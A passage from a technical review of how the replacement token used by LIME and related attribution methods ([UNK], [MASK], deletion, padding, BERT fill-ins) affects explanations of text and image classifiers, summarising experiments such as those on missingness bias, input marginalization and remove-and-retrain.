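Lopardo and colleagues applied this formula to a small neural classifier, with removed words replaced by [UNK]. The classifier has a single layer of attention. It gives the token at each position *t* an attention weight α_t, which determines how much that token counts, and a value vector *v_t*, which carries the token's content. It then adds up the weighted values and multiplies the result by an output vector *W* to get the score. For a word *j* at position *t*, the result is

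$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2}\, W \big( \alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t} \big)$$

The letter *h* marks the quantities for [UNK]. The vector *v_{h,t}* is the value of [UNK] at position *t*, and α_{h,t} is the attention it gets there in a text that contains only [UNK]. The actual classifier has several attention heads, which are copies of this mechanism with different parameters, and the full formula averages over them.

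This has the same structure as *e(w)* − *e(r)*. The word's contribution is its attention times its value, and LIME subtracts the contribution that [UNK] would make in the same place. A word whose contribution is similar to that of [UNK] gets a coefficient near zero, even if its attention is high. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the replacement token's embedding should be chosen carefully.

Unlike *e(r)* in the additive example, the [UNK] term depends on the position, because the classifier adds a position embedding to every token. Suppose a word at position 3 contributes 0.10 to the score and a word at position 9 contributes 0.08. If [UNK] would contribute 0.05 at position 3 and 0.01 at position 9, the differences are 0.05 and 0.07, so the word at position 9 ranks higher. The signed order can thus change even though the words do not interact.

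The factor of 3/2 appears to be too large. Under the theorem's assumptions, the classifier is almost additive, and for an additive score LIME's coefficient is the difference between the two contributions. The proof assumes that samples containing word *j* are equally likely to have any number of words removed, but these samples tend to have fewer words removed. Mardaoui and Garreau accounted for this in their calculations. The error would not affect the ranking, since the factor is the same for every word.

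The theorem needs several other assumptions that real classifiers rarely meet:

- The classifier has only one layer, and each word is a single token.
- All the words in the text are different.
- LIME uses a large bandwidth and many samples.
- The text is long, but still short compared with the maximum length that the classifier accepts.

The last assumption removes most of the interaction between words. In this classifier, padding fills the unused positions, has the same embedding as [UNK], and takes part in the attention. If most of the input is padding, replacing one word with [UNK] barely changes the total, so the other words keep their share of the attention. BERT excludes padding from the attention, so a masking token shares the attention only with the words of the text and the markers around it. It can then change how much those words count, as well as adding a contribution of its own.

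Lopardo and colleagues tested the formula on film reviews with a classifier that accepts up to 256 tokens. For a review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words, the formula agreed well with five runs of LIME. They report using LIME's default setting, which deletes words instead of replacing them with [UNK]. The choice may make little difference in their classifier, because deleting a word moves the later words forward and leaves an extra padding token at the end, and padding has the same embedding as [UNK]. Deletion and [UNK] would differ more in BERT. They also trained a classifier with six layers, but they used it to compare LIME's coefficients with attention weights and did not vary the replacement.

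### When the choice matters

The choice of replacement should matter little if the classifier gives the altered texts similar scores whichever replacement LIME uses. For the equal-weight average, suppose that switching replacements changes no sample's score by more than δ. Each coefficient is the difference between two averages, so it changes by at most 2δ. If the top word's coefficient is larger than the next one by more than 4δ in absolute size, that word stays on top. For example, if no probability changes by more than 0.03, a lead of more than 0.12 is enough.

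Lin and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out. The distance between the two lists of *d* attributions is at most 2√*d* times the largest change in any score. They were studying changes to the input or the model, but the bound depends only on the scores, so it also holds when a new replacement changes them. For LIME, the constant depends on the settings. These are worst-case limits, and the actual change is often much smaller.

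A word that dominates the text is therefore unlikely to lose first place. If "superb" adds +3.0 to an additive score and every other word adds between −0.5 and +0.5, "superb" stays first unless the replacement itself adds more than +1.25. Two words of opposite sign and similar strength change order much more easily. If "great" adds +2.0 and "dull" adds −1.9, a replacement that adds only +0.05 makes them equal in strength. Two strong words of the same sign are harder to reorder in an additive classifier. "Great" at +2.0 stays ahead of "good" at +1.5 unless the replacement adds more than +1.75, which would make it a strongly positive word itself.

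Weak words can easily change sign, because even a small *e(r)* may be larger than their contribution. This matters little to someone who looks only at the top three words, but more to someone who reads the highlighted text, where LIME gives positive and negative words different colours.

In a long text, even a nearly neutral masking token can have a large total effect. If each token adds 0.1 to the logit, a sample with half of its 35 words masked gains 1.75. This raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.85, where the logistic curve is about half as steep, so adding or removing a word changes the probability by about half as much.

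The choice of replacement matters most when a word's effect depends on its neighbours, as in "not good", and LIME regularly removes those neighbours. The same dependence occurs in questions, comparisons and conditional sentences. Deletion is also risky in texts where almost every word supports the same class, because a classifier that averages over words makes the neutral ones look like evidence against that class.

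Training can reduce the problem if it teaches the model to treat the replacement as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for its attributions because [MASK] replaced tokens very often during its language model's training. The paper argues that zero vectors and padding are unsuitable for models that generate text one token at a time, because such models never learn to treat either as missing information.

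Most classifiers have had no such training, so nothing in their training data determines what they should compute for "*r* good". Lin and colleagues show that two models can give the same score to every realistic input and still get different attributions if the removal method produces unrealistic inputs. Replacements A and B could then give the same explanation for one classifier and opposite explanations for another, even though the two classifiers agree on every text that a person would write.

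## What have experiments found when only the replacement changes?

Searches of arXiv found no study that runs LIME on one text classifier with several replacements and reports which top words change. A simple experiment would keep the classifier, the sentences and the random choice of removed words fixed, and compare the word rankings for deletion, UNKWORDZ, [UNK], [MASK] and a neutral word. Researchers have instead varied the replacement in texts and measured how often the classifier still predicts the right class, or varied it in images and compared LIME's explanations. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and use BERT-era classifiers or image networks of the same period.

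### LIME on text, with something else changed

Two papers show LIME's top words changing for the same kind of text, but neither changed the replacement. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020), by Hanjie Chen and Yangfeng Ji, changed the classifier. It compared LIME's explanations of ordinary classifiers with those of classifiers trained with a component that learns which words to mask. For film reviews, LIME's top three words for the ordinary classifiers included irrelevant ones such as "plot", "of" and "to". For the mask-trained classifiers, LIME picked out sentiment words that agreed with the prediction. The difference could arise because ordinary classifiers give erratic scores to texts with gaps, but the two kinds of classifier may also have learned to rely on different words. The comparison cannot separate these causes.

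Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, kept the model and the replacement (the string UNKWORDS) and changed only how they processed the scores. They ran LIME on GPT-4o-mini answering a medical exam question with four drugs as options, before and after correcting for the average effect of masking. The correction raised the weights of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" and lowered the weight of "suprapubic" (referring to part of the lower abdomen). Hematuria is a hallmark sign of poisoning by cyclophosphamide, one of the four drugs, so the new weights look medically sensible. Sridhar and colleagues selected the example themselves, and they caution that it still needs checking by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness. The size of the change suggests that the masking token's side effects on the weights were not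 negligible in this example.

### How much each replacement disturbs a text classifier

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argued that methods which remove pieces of text often produce invalid or ungrammatical language. Such inputs lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered accuracy on a set of film-review sentences by 16.38 points, while deleting a single token lowered it by 3.52 points. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the deleted words carried information. To measure how much the replacement contributes, an experiment must remove the same words in several ways.

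Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared replacements in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with different random seeds on two datasets. SST-2 consists of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Hase and colleagues then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy with five replacements: blocked attention, [MASK], deletion, a zero vector, and words sampled from a language model.

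Blocked attention and [MASK] disturbed the classifiers least. The table shows the largest margin by which the better of the two beat the third-best replacement.

| Classifier | Dataset | Lead over the third-best replacement (accuracy points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |

Other gaps were larger. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with [MASK]. Sampled words were regularly more than 10 points behind the best replacement, but that comparison is not quite fair. According to the supplement to their paper, Hase and colleagues used a single removal for sampled words to save computing time, but took the majority prediction over ten random removals for the other four replacements.

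These gaps put a lower limit on how often the replacement alone changes the predicted class. If accuracy with [MASK] is 10.45 points higher than with zero vectors, the predictions must differ for at least 10.45% of the sentences, or about 91 of the 872 in the SST-2 validation set. The true number may be higher, because sentences classified correctly only with zero vectors offset those classified correctly only with [MASK].

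Deletion and blocked attention both hide the removed token from the rest of the text, but only deletion changes the positions of the later tokens. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocked attention. The remaining words and their order were the same in both cases, so the change of position is the likely cause.

Accuracy is only an indirect guide to LIME's rankings, however. A replacement that shifted the score of every altered text by the same amount could lower accuracy a lot but barely change the word coefficients, because LIME's constant β₀ would account for the shift. Two replacements with equal accuracy could also lead to very different scores for individual texts. Hase and colleagues did not compare LIME's top words across replacements. They used their results to choose blocked attention for the version of LIME in their later experiments, rather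 than deletion, which is more common.

Their preference for [MASK] is also open to dispute. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends [UNK] over both deletion and [MASK]. In its example sentence, deleting the most important token changed the attention between the remaining tokens more than replacing it with [UNK] did. The paper objects to [MASK] because BERT learned to fill it with fitting words, so masking an important word may lower the score too little. If so, high accuracy with [MASK] could come partly from the classifier inferring the missing words from their context.

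Hase and colleagues did not test [UNK], and one sentence is weak evidence in its favour. Their results suggest that guessing at [MASK] is not the whole explanation, because [MASK] and blocked attention disturbed the classifiers least, and blocked attention gives the model no [MASK] to fill. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) provides separate evidence that [MASK] can be more neutral than [PAD]. An ideal baseline would give an output near zero, and the model's output was 0.07 for 100 [MASK] tokens and 1.12 for 100 [PAD] tokens.

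### Removing whole sentences

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to remove larger pieces of text. In *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) compared deleting a random sentence from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages with deleting the same number of random words. They used BERT to embed each whole text, then compared the embeddings of the altered and original texts using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. The distance was 8.6 after deleting words and 4.1 after deleting sentences.

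Deleting even a few words detectably changed a text's embedding. In a second experiment, Rychener and colleagues deleted five words from each text, less than one per sentence on average, and trained a random forest to tell the altered texts from the originals by their embeddings. They repeated this with four language models and with text from Wikipedia, Amazon, the New York Times and Reddit. The random forest detected missing words much more reliably than a missing sentence, for which its accuracy was close to chance in most cases. With RoBERTa's embeddings, however, it could also detect a missing sentence, though less reliably than missing words.

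They also tested whether removing sentences gives better explanations, using a benchmark in which the important sentence is known. With ten samples per text, their sentence-based method scored 88.55 on the main measure of finding that sentence, and LIME scored 37.70. With 100 samples, LIME reached 58.04. More natural inputs are only one possible reason for the difference. Passages average about 138 words but only five sentences, so LIME had to estimate about 138 coefficients from ten samples, and the sentence-based method only five. Both methods deleted text, so the experiment varied the size of the removed unit, not the replacement.

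### LIME on images, with different colours

The effect of the replacement on LIME itself has been easier to see in images, where LIME covers patches with a colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues used "missingness bias" to mean the errors that such coverings introduce into a model's predictions. They compared two kinds of image classifier on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled images. One, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and therefore needs a value for every pixel. The other, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and processes them like the tokens of a text, so it can leave some out.

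When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its output seemed to depend more on the pattern of black squares than on what was still visible. Once a quarter of an image was black, when ResNet-50's prediction changed, the new one was mostly unrelated to the image's content. The vision transformer, which received fewer patches instead of blacked-out ones, often kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

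The same happened with other fillings, including the average colour of the dataset and random colours. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but left some of the image visible. Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the subject of images they had blurred completely.

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found a sign of the same problem. They blacked out more and more square patches of each image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all stages. The average was 0.340 when they removed the most important patches first and 0.181 when they removed patches at random. Losing the main object early reduced accuracy less than scattering black squares over the image, which they attribute to the scattered squares looking like a maze.

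Jain and colleagues tested LIME by explaining each prediction with eight replacement colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or to the maximum. They compared the top-k patches for all 28 pairs of colours using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 patches with ten in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

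For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction made with different replacement colours, such as red and blue, agreed almost as little as random explanations. Each explanation in this experiment lists 20 important patches out of 196, so two random lists share about two patches and have a similarity of roughly 0.05.

The vision transformer's explanations agreed perfectly across colours, but only because the model dropped the removed patches instead of filling them with a colour. Perfect agreement also requires LIME to remove the same random sets of patches each time. If Jain and colleagues also reused these sets for the ResNet, LIME's run-to-run noise cannot explain why the ResNet's explanations differed between colours.

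Low agreement alone does not show which explanation is wrong, so Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and checked how quickly the prediction changed. For each model, they compared its own LIME explanation with one from a copy trained with a different seed, one from the other type of model, and a random one. On ResNet-50, the prediction changed at about the same rate whichever explanation they used, because covering any patches was enough to disrupt the prediction. On the vision transformer, the model's own explanation worked best, followed by the one from its copy.

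Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to skip patches. Their method, layer masking, reapplies the mask at every layer and fills the edges of each gap with the average of neighbouring values, so that the network does not respond to an artificial border. They ran LIME on 512 images with black patches, grey patches and layer masking. They divided the images into regions in three ways, using the segmentation algorithm Quickshift, the segmentation algorithm SLIC, or a grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares.

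| Measure | Replacement | Quickshift | Squares | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removing the top 20 regions (lower is better) | black | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| | grey | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.574 |
| | layer masking | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.406 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top 20 regions to the object's outline (higher is better) | black | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.131 |
| | grey | 0.231 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
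| | layer masking | 0.273 | 0.186 | 0.216 |

Accuracy falls further when LIME has found regions that the model needs, so layer masking produced the best explanations on this test. Balasubramanian and Feizi always removed the top regions by turning them grey, whichever replacement LIME had used. This probably favoured the explanations made with grey, yet layer masking still beat them. The advantage of grey over black is less convincing, since it may partly come from using grey in both the explanation and the test.

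Unlike those of Jain and colleagues, the Jaccard figures here measure how closely LIME's top regions match an outline of the object in the photograph, taken from an existing dataset. They do not measure agreement between replacements. A high value means that the explanation points to the object, as a person would expect, but the explanation may still be unfaithful, because the classifier may really rely on the background.

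In one of their examples, changing the replacement changed the sign of some of LIME's weights. The photograph contains a Bernese mountain dog and a tabby cat, which are ResNet-50's top two predictions. With black or grey patches, LIME's explanation of the dog prediction gave high positive weights to parts of the cat and negative weights to parts of the dog. With layer masking, the explanation was much closer to what people would expect. This is only one picture, but the classifier, image and prediction were the same each time.

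### What carries over from images to words

LIME's arithmetic is the same for text as for images, but the size of the effect probably differs, because the near-random agreement came from a convolutional network. BERT is a transformer, and Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer showed less missingness bias than ResNet-50, even when they blacked out its patches instead of dropping them.

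The replacement can still affect transformers, though. Sridhar and colleagues give the example of a vision transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan. When they replaced irrelevant patches with black, the model changed its prediction to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

Removing words from a sentence is easier than removing parts of an image, as both groups that tested LIME on images note, but the results of Hase and colleagues show that it can still disturb the classifier. The success of dropping image patches doesn't support LIME's default of deleting words either. When a vision transformer drops a patch, the remaining patches keep their original positions, so the equivalent in text is blocking attention to a word rather than deleting it.

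Results from images may even understate some of the risks for text. Neighbouring patches of a dog's fur contain much the same evidence, so a classifier can lose several of them without much effect. A sentence often lacks this redundancy. If LIME removes "not" from "not good", nothing else in the phrase carries the same information, so the score depends heavily on how the classifier processes the gap.

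The shape of a gap can also reveal what was there. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 could sometimes identify sunglasses or an obelisk from the outline of the grey or black area that covered the object. Masked text can leave a similar but weaker clue. When software masks each token separately, it replaces a long, rare word with several [MASK] tokens in a row, and their number suggests what kind of word is missing.

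### Tests in which the replacement made little difference

Some experiments on language models found that the replacement hardly mattered. An appendix to *SyntaxShap* (2024), which introduces a method for explaining generated text, compares two ways of removing the tokens that an explanation marks as unimportant: setting the attention to them to zero, and replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary. For Mistral 7B, the faithfulness scores were nearly the same. For GPT-2, an older and smaller model, random tokens gave slightly lower scores. In both models, the choice did not change the relative performance of the explanation methods.

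*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a similar check. It scores attribution methods by replacing tokens and measuring the effect on the model, using first zero vectors and then the embedding of a padding token as the replacement. With padding, one of the paper's own methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Switching to padding did not change how the paper's methods ranked against their competitors on the LLaMA and Qwen models. The paper does not claim this for Gemma, the third model family it tested.

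These results suggest that changing the replacement does not always change a model's outputs much. If Mistral's outputs on the altered texts had differed greatly between the two strategies, the faithfulness scores would probably have differed too. Small differences in output would also mean small differences in LIME's coefficients. But both papers changed the replacement only when they scored finished explanations, so their tests could not have detected a change in how an explanation ranks the words. They also report averages over many texts, and one method can beat another on average with either replacement even if the top word in a particular sentence depends on which replacement LIME uses.

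The replacement itself can also make scores similar, as it did when all four explanations of ResNet-50 performed alike. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) gives an example from DNA models, where researchers hide a letter by replacing it with N. DNABERT-2 groups common strings of letters into single tokens, and an N breaks up these groups. Hiding 20 to 50 letters made the input 1.28 to 1.67 times as long in tokens. Because this happens whichever letters an attribution method ranks highest, it adds the same disturbance to every method's score and makes good and bad methods look more alike. UNKWORDZ could have a similar effect on BERT, since the tokenizer splits it into several pieces.

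### Training the classifier on inputs with gaps

LIME accurately reflects the score the classifier outputs for "[MASK] good", so one might argue that there is no bias to remove. Hase and colleagues agree that, for a single trained model, confidence unambiguously dropped because someone replaced some of the input. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to an unfamiliar input may depend on something else.

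They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained to give the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its score for "superb", a method that uses [MASK] compares that score with the score for [MASK] alone. Training teaches the classifier the first score, but [MASK] never appears in the training data, so the second depends largely on the pre-trained model, the random seed and other settings. Suppose two copies both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, while one gives [MASK] 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The attribution of "superb" is 0.45 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. (These numbers are invented.)

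Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every training text with the same label but a random 50% to 95% of the tokens missing. Some of the training texts that could leave the fragment "[MASK] good" are positive and others, such as "not good", are negative. The classifier learns how often each label goes with the tokens that remain, which gives its score for the fragment a basis in the data.

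The training raised BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. The only significant difference that Hase and colleagues report is 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. They trained separate classifiers for each replacement, so the result shows only that several replacements work about equally well when the classifier has trained with them. A classifier trained with [MASK] might still give different explanations with UNKWORDZ.

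Accuracy on complete texts fell slightly, by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on one dataset to a loss of 1.46 on another.

After this training, LIME's explanations scored lower on comprehensiveness, a common test that measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the top words are missing. The score fell on all six datasets, for example from 52.02 to 36.25 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Hase and colleagues argue that the earlier scores were misleadingly high, because it is easier to push a classifier's confidence to an extreme with inputs it has never trained on. Another possibility is that a classifier trained on texts with gaps learns to use several clues at once, so losing a few words matters less. In either case, the lower score does not show that the explanations got worse.

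Jain and colleagues obtained a comparable result with images. After they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, its own LIME explanation became clearly better than the alternatives at finding patches that changed the prediction. But they also point out that, in general, an explanation of a retrained model may not hold for the original. A developer can train a classifier this way before using it, but an auditor who wants to know why an existing classifier rejected an application cannot replace it.

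Training a model on inputs with gaps can also solve only part of the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey areas. It handled grey patches well, but its predictions for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths still seemed to depend on the shape of the covered area.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

MCal, a method from Sridhar and colleagues, adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model itself. It multiplies the model's logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. It fits the matrix and constants so that predictions on inputs with words removed match the model's predictions on the complete inputs as closely as possible. For a question with four possible answers, this requires only 20 numbers. MCal works best with a separate correction for each share of removed words, such as 10% or 20%, because the bias depends on how much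 is missing.

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when parts of the input are missing. The measure is zero if the frequencies stay the same, and about 0.19 if a model that predicted two classes equally often comes to predict them 80% and 20% of the time. For text, they tested Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions. Fine-tuning it on questions with gaps left biases of 0.170 and 0.152. The same treatment left less than 0.03 on three sets of medical images and less than 0.01 on three sets of tabular data. Training on gaps may therefore be less effective for a language model that answers questions than it was for BERT on SNLI, although the two papers used different measures and removed different shares of the text.

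MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did when it used several corrections for different shares of missing words, but it typically did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all shares. The evidence that MCal improves LIME comes mostly from images. Sridhar and colleagues measured the quality of LIME's explanations on brain scans, but for text they show only selected examples, such as the one about hematuria.

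They conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the model's outputs. This could be true of the additive classifier from the previous section. If each replacement adds *e(r)* to the score, a sample with *s* missing words gains *s* · *e(r)*, and a separate correction for each *s* can subtract this amount. LIME's coefficient for a word then changes from *e(w)* − *e(r)* to *e(w)*, as if the replacement were neutral.

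The correction cannot fix the "not good" example in the same way. With replacement B, the classifier gives "not *r*" a score of −0.2 and "*r* good" a score of −0.6. Each text is missing one word, so MCal multiplies both scores by the same positive number and adds the same constant. "*r* good" therefore still scores below "not *r*", and LIME still ranks "good" as more negative than "not". MCal can remove a bias that depends on how many words are missing, but for a classifier with a single score it cannot remove one that depends on which words are missing.

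## Do plausible fill-in words give better explanations?

Filling each gap with a word that fits the sentence gives the classifier more natural text, but there is only weak evidence that this improves the explanations. The most thorough comparison found no benefit for leave-one-out, and for LIME it found a small benefit on one kind of test and none on another. Fill-in words also cause problems, because the language model that chooses them may put back the word LIME removed, and its guesses become part of what LIME measures.

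### Averaging over BERT's suggestions

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed a form of leave-one-out that replaces the removed word with many plausible words instead of one fixed token. Harbecke and Alt made a similar proposal in the same year. BERT receives the sentence with [MASK] in the gap and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of standing there. The classifier then scores the sentence with each candidate in turn, and the method averages the scores, weighted by BERT's probabilities:

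$$\bar f_{-i} = \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{-i})\; f(x_{-i}, v)$$

Here *x₋ᵢ* is the text without token *i*, *V* is BERT's vocabulary, and *f(x₋ᵢ, v)* is the classifier's probability when *v* fills the gap. The attribution compares this average with the score of the original text *x*, using log-odds:

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} \;-\; \log_2 \frac{\bar f_{-i}}{1-\bar f_{-i}}$$

Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

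The table applies the formula to "superb" in the sentence "Slow start but the acting is superb throughout", which the classifier gives a probability of 0.91. All the numbers are invented, and BERT has only four suggestions.

| Word in the gap | BERT's probability | Classifier's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| poor | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
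| superb | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 |

The products add up to an average of 0.726, which makes the attribution 1.93. If BERT gave the probability of "poor" to "excellent" instead, the average would rise to 0.886 and the attribution would fall to 0.38, although the classifier would be the same. Input marginalization compares the classifier's output for "superb" with its average output for the words BERT predicts in that position, so "superb" gets a small attribution when BERT mostly predicts other words of praise.

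Averaging over every possible fill-in takes a lot of computation because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Kim and colleagues therefore kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, which left 791 per gap on average and barely changed the attributions. Explaining a 20-word sentence still takes almost 16,000 classifier scores, compared with about 20 for ordinary leave-one-out.

They tested the method on sentences from SST-2, the film reviews from the previous section. The test replaces the highest-ranked words one by one, up to 20% of the sentence, and plots how the classifier's probability falls. A smaller area under this curve means the explanation better identified the words the classifier relies on. Over 700 sentences, the average area was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5170 for leave-one-out with [UNK] and 0.5284 for leave-one-out with [PAD]. They call the [PAD] version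 "zero" because [PAD] is entry number 0 in the vocabulary. They left out [MASK] because the classifiers had never been trained on it, and they did not test deletion.

Input marginalization also did better on two smaller checks. It gave neutral words an average attribution of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for [PAD]. In positive reviews, 72% of the words that people had tagged as positive were among its ten highest-ranked words, compared with 64% for [PAD]. But SST sentences average only about 20 tokens, so a list of ten random words would contain about half of the positive ones.

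### A test that shares its replacement with the method

The area test also replaces words, and Kim and colleagues used BERT to choose the replacements there too. *Double Trouble*, by Thang Pham and colleagues, reproduced their result, then repeated the test by deleting words instead of replacing them. It also added leave-one-out with deletion to the comparison. The table gives the areas, and lower is better. e-SNLI is a version of the sentence-pair dataset SNLI in which people have highlighted the important words.

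| Dataset | Replacement in the test | Input marginalization | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT's words | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2 | deletion | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI | BERT's words | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI | deletion | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

On both datasets, input marginalization is best when the test replaces words with BERT's. When the test deletes words, deletion is best and input marginalization is worst. The pattern is the same on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplies the replacement words instead of BERT.

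In leave-one-out with deletion, the top-ranked word is the one whose deletion lowers the classifier's score the most. A test that begins by deleting the top-ranked word therefore always gives this method the best possible result at that step, whatever the classifier does. The test removes only four words from a 20-word sentence, so the first step strongly affects the area.

Neither version of the test can show which replacement gives better explanations. Pham and colleagues measured the bias only for the two versions in the table, but they argue that it also affects related tests, including comprehensiveness, which removes the top words all at once, and sufficiency, which keeps only the top words. By the same reasoning, a comprehensiveness test that masks words with [UNK] will tend to give higher scores to explanations made with [UNK].

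### Words that BERT can guess

Input marginalization also has a weakness that has nothing to do with testing. Let *p* be the probability that BERT gives the original word, and let *g* be the average score with the other candidates. The change in the classifier's probability is then

$$f(x) - \bar f_{-i} = (1-p)\,\big(f(x) - g\big)$$

If BERT is nearly certain of the original word, removing that word barely changes the classifier's average output, however strongly the classifier relies on it. *Double Trouble* cites a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.9793, so removing it can change the average by at most about 0.02.

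Another example is a pair of sentences in which one group of people prepares hot air balloons for takeoff and another prepares cars for racing. The classifier correctly labels the pair a contradiction, and people marked "hot" and "air" as important. Given the other two words of "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.9877 and "balloons" with 0.9628. Each word therefore gets an attribution near zero, even if the classifier's decision depends entirely on the phrase.

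BERT can often guess a hidden word from the rest of the text. When Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time, BERT's top suggestion was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, a set of questions about passages of roughly 300 tokens. Longer texts give BERT more clues. When BERT guessed correctly, its average probability for the word was between 0.81 and 0.86, and from this they calculate that the word's attribution can be at most about 0.19.

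That ceiling applies to differences in probability but not to differences in log-odds. Suppose the classifier gives the original text a score of 0.999, BERT predicts the original word with a probability of 0.98, and the classifier's score averages 0.5 when other candidates fill the gap. The attribution is only 0.01 in probability but 3.5 in log-odds. If the original word were excluded from the candidates, the log-odds attribution would be 10.0. The word's predictability therefore cuts the attribution by about two thirds, which can easily change a ranking, but doesn't bring it close to zero. The claim in *Double Trouble* that predictable words always get near-zero attributions is too strong for very confident classifiers.

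Pham and colleagues also tested whether the attributions depend on the classifier by replacing the weights of its last layer with random numbers, which should drastically change any faithful explanation. On SST-2, the attributions of 62% of words changed sign under input marginalization, compared with 71% under leave-one-out with deletion. The average change in size was 0.31 for input marginalization and 0.46 for deletion. For "hot", "air" and "balloons", the attributions from input marginalization stayed near zero across three different sets of random weights.

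One of Kim and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. They explained the same classifier twice, using ordinary BERT to fill in the masked words and then a BERT they had trained further on film reviews. The attribution of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They took this as an improvement, since neither word should be a strong sign of sentiment. But the classifier hadn't changed. A language model trained on thousands of film reviews is better at guessing "film", and this alone would push the attribution towards zero. The same effect would make a classifier that really was biased by the word "film" look less biased.

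### Removing words and retraining

A classifier may give erratic scores to texts with gaps, so a drop in its confidence when words are removed doesn't reliably show whether an explanation found the right words. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) avoids this problem by training new classifiers on texts with gaps. The researcher computes attributions for every text in the training and validation sets, removes the top 10% of words from each text, trains new classifiers on the altered training set and measures their accuracy on the altered validation set. If the explanations found the informative words, the new classifiers have less to learn from, so lower accuracy indicates better explanations.

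Pham and colleagues trained five new BERT classifiers on SST-2 for each setting. Accuracy on complete texts was 92.62%, and removing 10% of the words at random lowered it only to 89.22%. Removing the words ranked highest by leave-one-out with deletion lowered it to 74.59%, and removing those ranked highest by input marginalization lowered it to 76.22%. Both methods find informative words, and deletion did slightly better.

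They repeated the comparison with 20% and 30% of the words removed, and again with BERT's words in the gaps instead of deletion. Of the six comparisons, only the one above was statistically significant (p = 0.037). One such result in six can easily occur by chance, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods are about equal than that deletion is better.

Remove-and-retrain measures whether the top words carry information about the label, which is not quite the same as whether the original classifier used them. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and the classifier relies only on "superb", a faithful explanation ranks "superb" first. But once "superb" is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "brilliant" instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful explanation scores poorly.

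### Which words people highlight

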